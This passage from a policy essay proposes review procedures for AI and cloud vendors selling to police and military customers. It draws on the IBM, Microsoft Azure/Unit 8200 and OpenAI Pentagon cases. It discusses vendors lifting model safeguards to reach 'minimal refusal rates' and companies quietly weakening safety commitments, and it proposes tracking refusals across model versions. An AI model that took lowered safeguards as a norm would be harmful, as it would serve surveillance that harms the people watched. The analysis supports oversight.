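Storage alerts should also compare current use with the starting amount in the register. If a customer's storage grows by 10% a month, an alert set at 25% a month never goes off, yet the customer stores 3.1 times as much after one year and 9.8 times as much after two. An alert set at three times the amount in the register would go off in the twelfth month. The alert proves nothing by itself, so the reviewer should send the customer a written question and record the answer in the register. If the customer gives a different explanation two years later, the reviewer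 will notice.

The EU AI Act's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, in proportion to the risk. The duty doesn't cover the "sensitive operational data" of police customers, which *Chapter IX* defines as data on preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A monthly storage total would rarely fit that definition, so a vendor could probably still monitor it. Article 72 monitoring is also meant to check that a system keeps meeting the Act's requirements, and a system can meet them all while an agency uses it on far more people than before.

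### Who can say no, and who finds out

None of this helps if the reviewer can only advise, as at Ericsson, where the sales organisation decides. The contracts can be very large. In 2023 Microsoft expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to internal documents that +972 Magazine describes. Somebody whose pay depends on such a contract shouldn't make the final decision on it. Bolten set a similar rule for agencies, under which the official who approves a privacy assessment can't be the one buying the system or the one who did the assessment.

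The contract must also give the vendor the right to withdraw a feature, suspend a service, and ask questions before raising a limit. A vendor loses less by refusing early, and the refusal achieves more. Unit 8200, for example, had time to copy its archive before Microsoft withdrew.

Outsiders need enough information to check whether any of this happens. Judging by Zhu's study of safety frameworks, in which AI developers promise to test their models for dangerous abilities, companies often don't volunteer it. Zhu traced 710 commitments between consecutive versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared the changes with what each company announced. Companies did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes and did not mention 30% at all. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies announced 70% of these vaguely or not at all, compared with 52% of the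 changes that strengthened a commitment.

A language model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages may be off. The study also covers promises about catastrophic risk, not product features. Still, the pattern is what a critic of gradual change would predict. Zhu found that the more separate items a company listed, the fewer changes went unannounced, and argues that readers of a general justification learn why a document changed but not what changed. A vendor could therefore publish an itemised list of changes to its usage policy and to the surveillance-related abilities of its standard product. It could add yearly counts of flagged requests, conditions and refusals, sorted by the seven questions.

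Without such a list, people have to guess. EFF complained in 2026 that Microsoft had not yet disclosed the full scope of its findings on the Israeli military or said exactly which services it had suspended. When news outlets reported that the company had dismissed its general manager for Israel, EFF could only infer a connection with the investigation.

### IBM, Azure and the refusal rate

The procedure can be tested on three cases whose outcomes are known. This is an easy test because the questions were written with such cases in mind, so the results show what the procedure could flag but not how often it would succeed.

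| Case | What the vendor would have seen | What would have triggered a review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's video search | Tests of searches by age, hair and skin tone | Search | By 2012 |
| IBM's video search | A sale to Davao City in the Philippines | New customer | 2012 |
| Microsoft's Azure | A signals intelligence unit planning to move most of its data | Volume, and a new purpose | From late 2021 |
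| Microsoft's Azure | A plan to multiply that data tenfold | Volume | 2023 |
| OpenAI's Pentagon models | The phrase "minimal refusal rates" | A relaxed limit | By early February 2026 |

IBM's register for New York would have begun in 2010 with abandoned bags, cars going the wrong way and searches by clothing colour, all for counter-terrorism in part of Manhattan. A cumulative review in 2012 would have compared these with searches for the bodies and faces of subway passengers. The engineers who worried about where the project was heading could have filled in a form that someone outside the project had to answer.

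The reviewer might still have said yes. The New York police maintain that searching for a suspect who matches a witness's description is neither illegal nor improper, and many reviewers would have agreed in 2012. But the reviewer could have kept skin-tone search out of the standard product, as Nokia did with a risky capability of its own. The Davao sale would have been harder to defend, given what Human Rights Watch had already found there. Type Investigations found that IBM's own documents promoting its "Smarter Cities" platform confirmed that police in Davao were using the software in drug enforcement. The marketing staff knew about this use, but nobody had asked them to tell a reviewer. The procedure would have missed what later buyers did on their own premises, such as the campus police who placed cameras along a route that protesters use.

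The review would have given its earliest warning, relative to the harm, in the Azure case. Microsoft met the unit's commander in November 2021 and disabled services 46 months later, in September 2025. The customer's identity and the data volume would each have triggered a review before engineering work began, and the planned tenfold growth would have triggered another in 2023. If the whistleblowers' account is right, the August 2025 request to raise data transfer limits would have triggered the volume question again while Microsoft still had a decision to make.

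The procedure can't show whose voices were on the recordings. The unit could have said it was testing security, which is how Microsoft describes the work, and a reviewer at head office would have had little evidence to contradict it. The Israeli staff who had heard that the files were audio might have been barred from passing this on. A reviewer could also have approved one subscription while the work continued in another of the army's hundreds, or on the army's own servers, which Microsoft says it can't see into. The best a reviewer could have done in 2021 was insist on a written purpose and refuse the request if the unit wouldn't give one.

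OpenAI's case is different because, by its own account, the company objected to the Pentagon's phrase and had it removed. If so, something like the seventh question worked. But Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. "Minimal refusal rates" is a modest step from the version on those systems but a large one from the public ChatGPT, and in a cumulative review, a reviewer would have had to justify the whole change.

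The review would still have missed a drop in the refusal rate that didn't come from a contract term. Engineers might train a new model on the customer's tests, or the standard model might become more compliant. A vendor can catch some of these changes by running a fixed set of requests on every version and recording which ones the model declines. The vendor would need to sort the refusals by type, because a single rate combines mistaken refusals with justified ones.

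### Cost, lost sales, secrecy and compulsion

Vendors will say that this is too much work, as medical device makers did. When the FDA tried in 2011 to update its advice on which changes need a new filing, the industry claimed that filings would grow exponentially. Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing the draft by law in 2012, according to the law firm Sidley (2017). The FDA published its final guidance five years later, and it still includes the cumulative comparison. Under that guidance, a change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores a device to its approved specification, usually doesn't need a filing. A vendor could similarly exempt security patches and bug fixes.

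One or two reviewers are a minor expense for a large vendor. Delay is a bigger problem, because 134 requests a year would wait for a decision and most of them would be harmless. A small company with three government customers couldn't afford a full-time reviewer, but it would have far fewer requests, and its founders probably know what each customer is doing.

Losing sales is a bigger threat, because a competitor can skip the review. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, on terms reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Axios also reported that an official admitted in February that the dispute with Anthropic helped the Pentagon by showing Anthropic's three rivals what to expect in their own talks. No internal procedure removes that pressure,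 which is the best argument for legally requiring all vendors to adopt the minimum checks at the same time.

Customer pressure does not always determine the outcome, though. A senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, so a vendor whose product is already in place has some room to insist on conditions. Most reviews also end in conditions rather than refusals, as about three-quarters of Ericsson's did in 2025. Publicity can also counter the pressure. Within days of OpenAI's original agreement with the Pentagon, Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported that the two had agreed to add protections against surveillance after a widespread backlash.

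Secrecy limits what reviewers can learn and what outsiders can check. The Intercept (2026) had to sue to obtain the Pentagon's AI contracts, and many of the pages it received were heavily redacted. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since an agency can't publish whom it is watching. A vendor can still employ reviewers with the right clearances, who report to the head of the review and not to the sales team. It can also publish totals without revealing sensitive details. Disclosing that it reviewed 30 requests to relax a limit and refused four would not help a foreign spy, and the public would have learned more about the Pentagon agreements from such a disclosure than from the redacted pages. Bolten's guidance similarly lets agencies withhold an assessment for security reasons but still requires them to do one. If a customer's country forbids even cleared staff to report to head office, the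 vendor has to decide whether to sell something it can't supervise.

Legal compulsion is the hardest objection to answer. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, has proposed a clause that would extend the Pentagon's "any lawful" standard to civilian contracts. According to Lawfare, the draft would bar AI systems from refusing to produce data or analyses on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". A vendor that signed such a clause could no longer use its usage policy to stop a lawful request, even if its own reviewers voted to refuse it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic was another form of compulsion.

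A vendor in that position still has a few options. The quoted wording concerns what a system declines to do, and doesn't obviously oblige the vendor to build a new search tool, connect a new database or raise a storage limit on request. Leaving a function out may therefore protect people better than including it and training the model to refuse, which is also the lesson of the switches in Athens. The vendor can also decline to bid, although it would lose the customer. And it can keep maintaining the register. A court or legislature that later wants to know how a product for summarising letters came to rank their writers will need a dated list of the changes.
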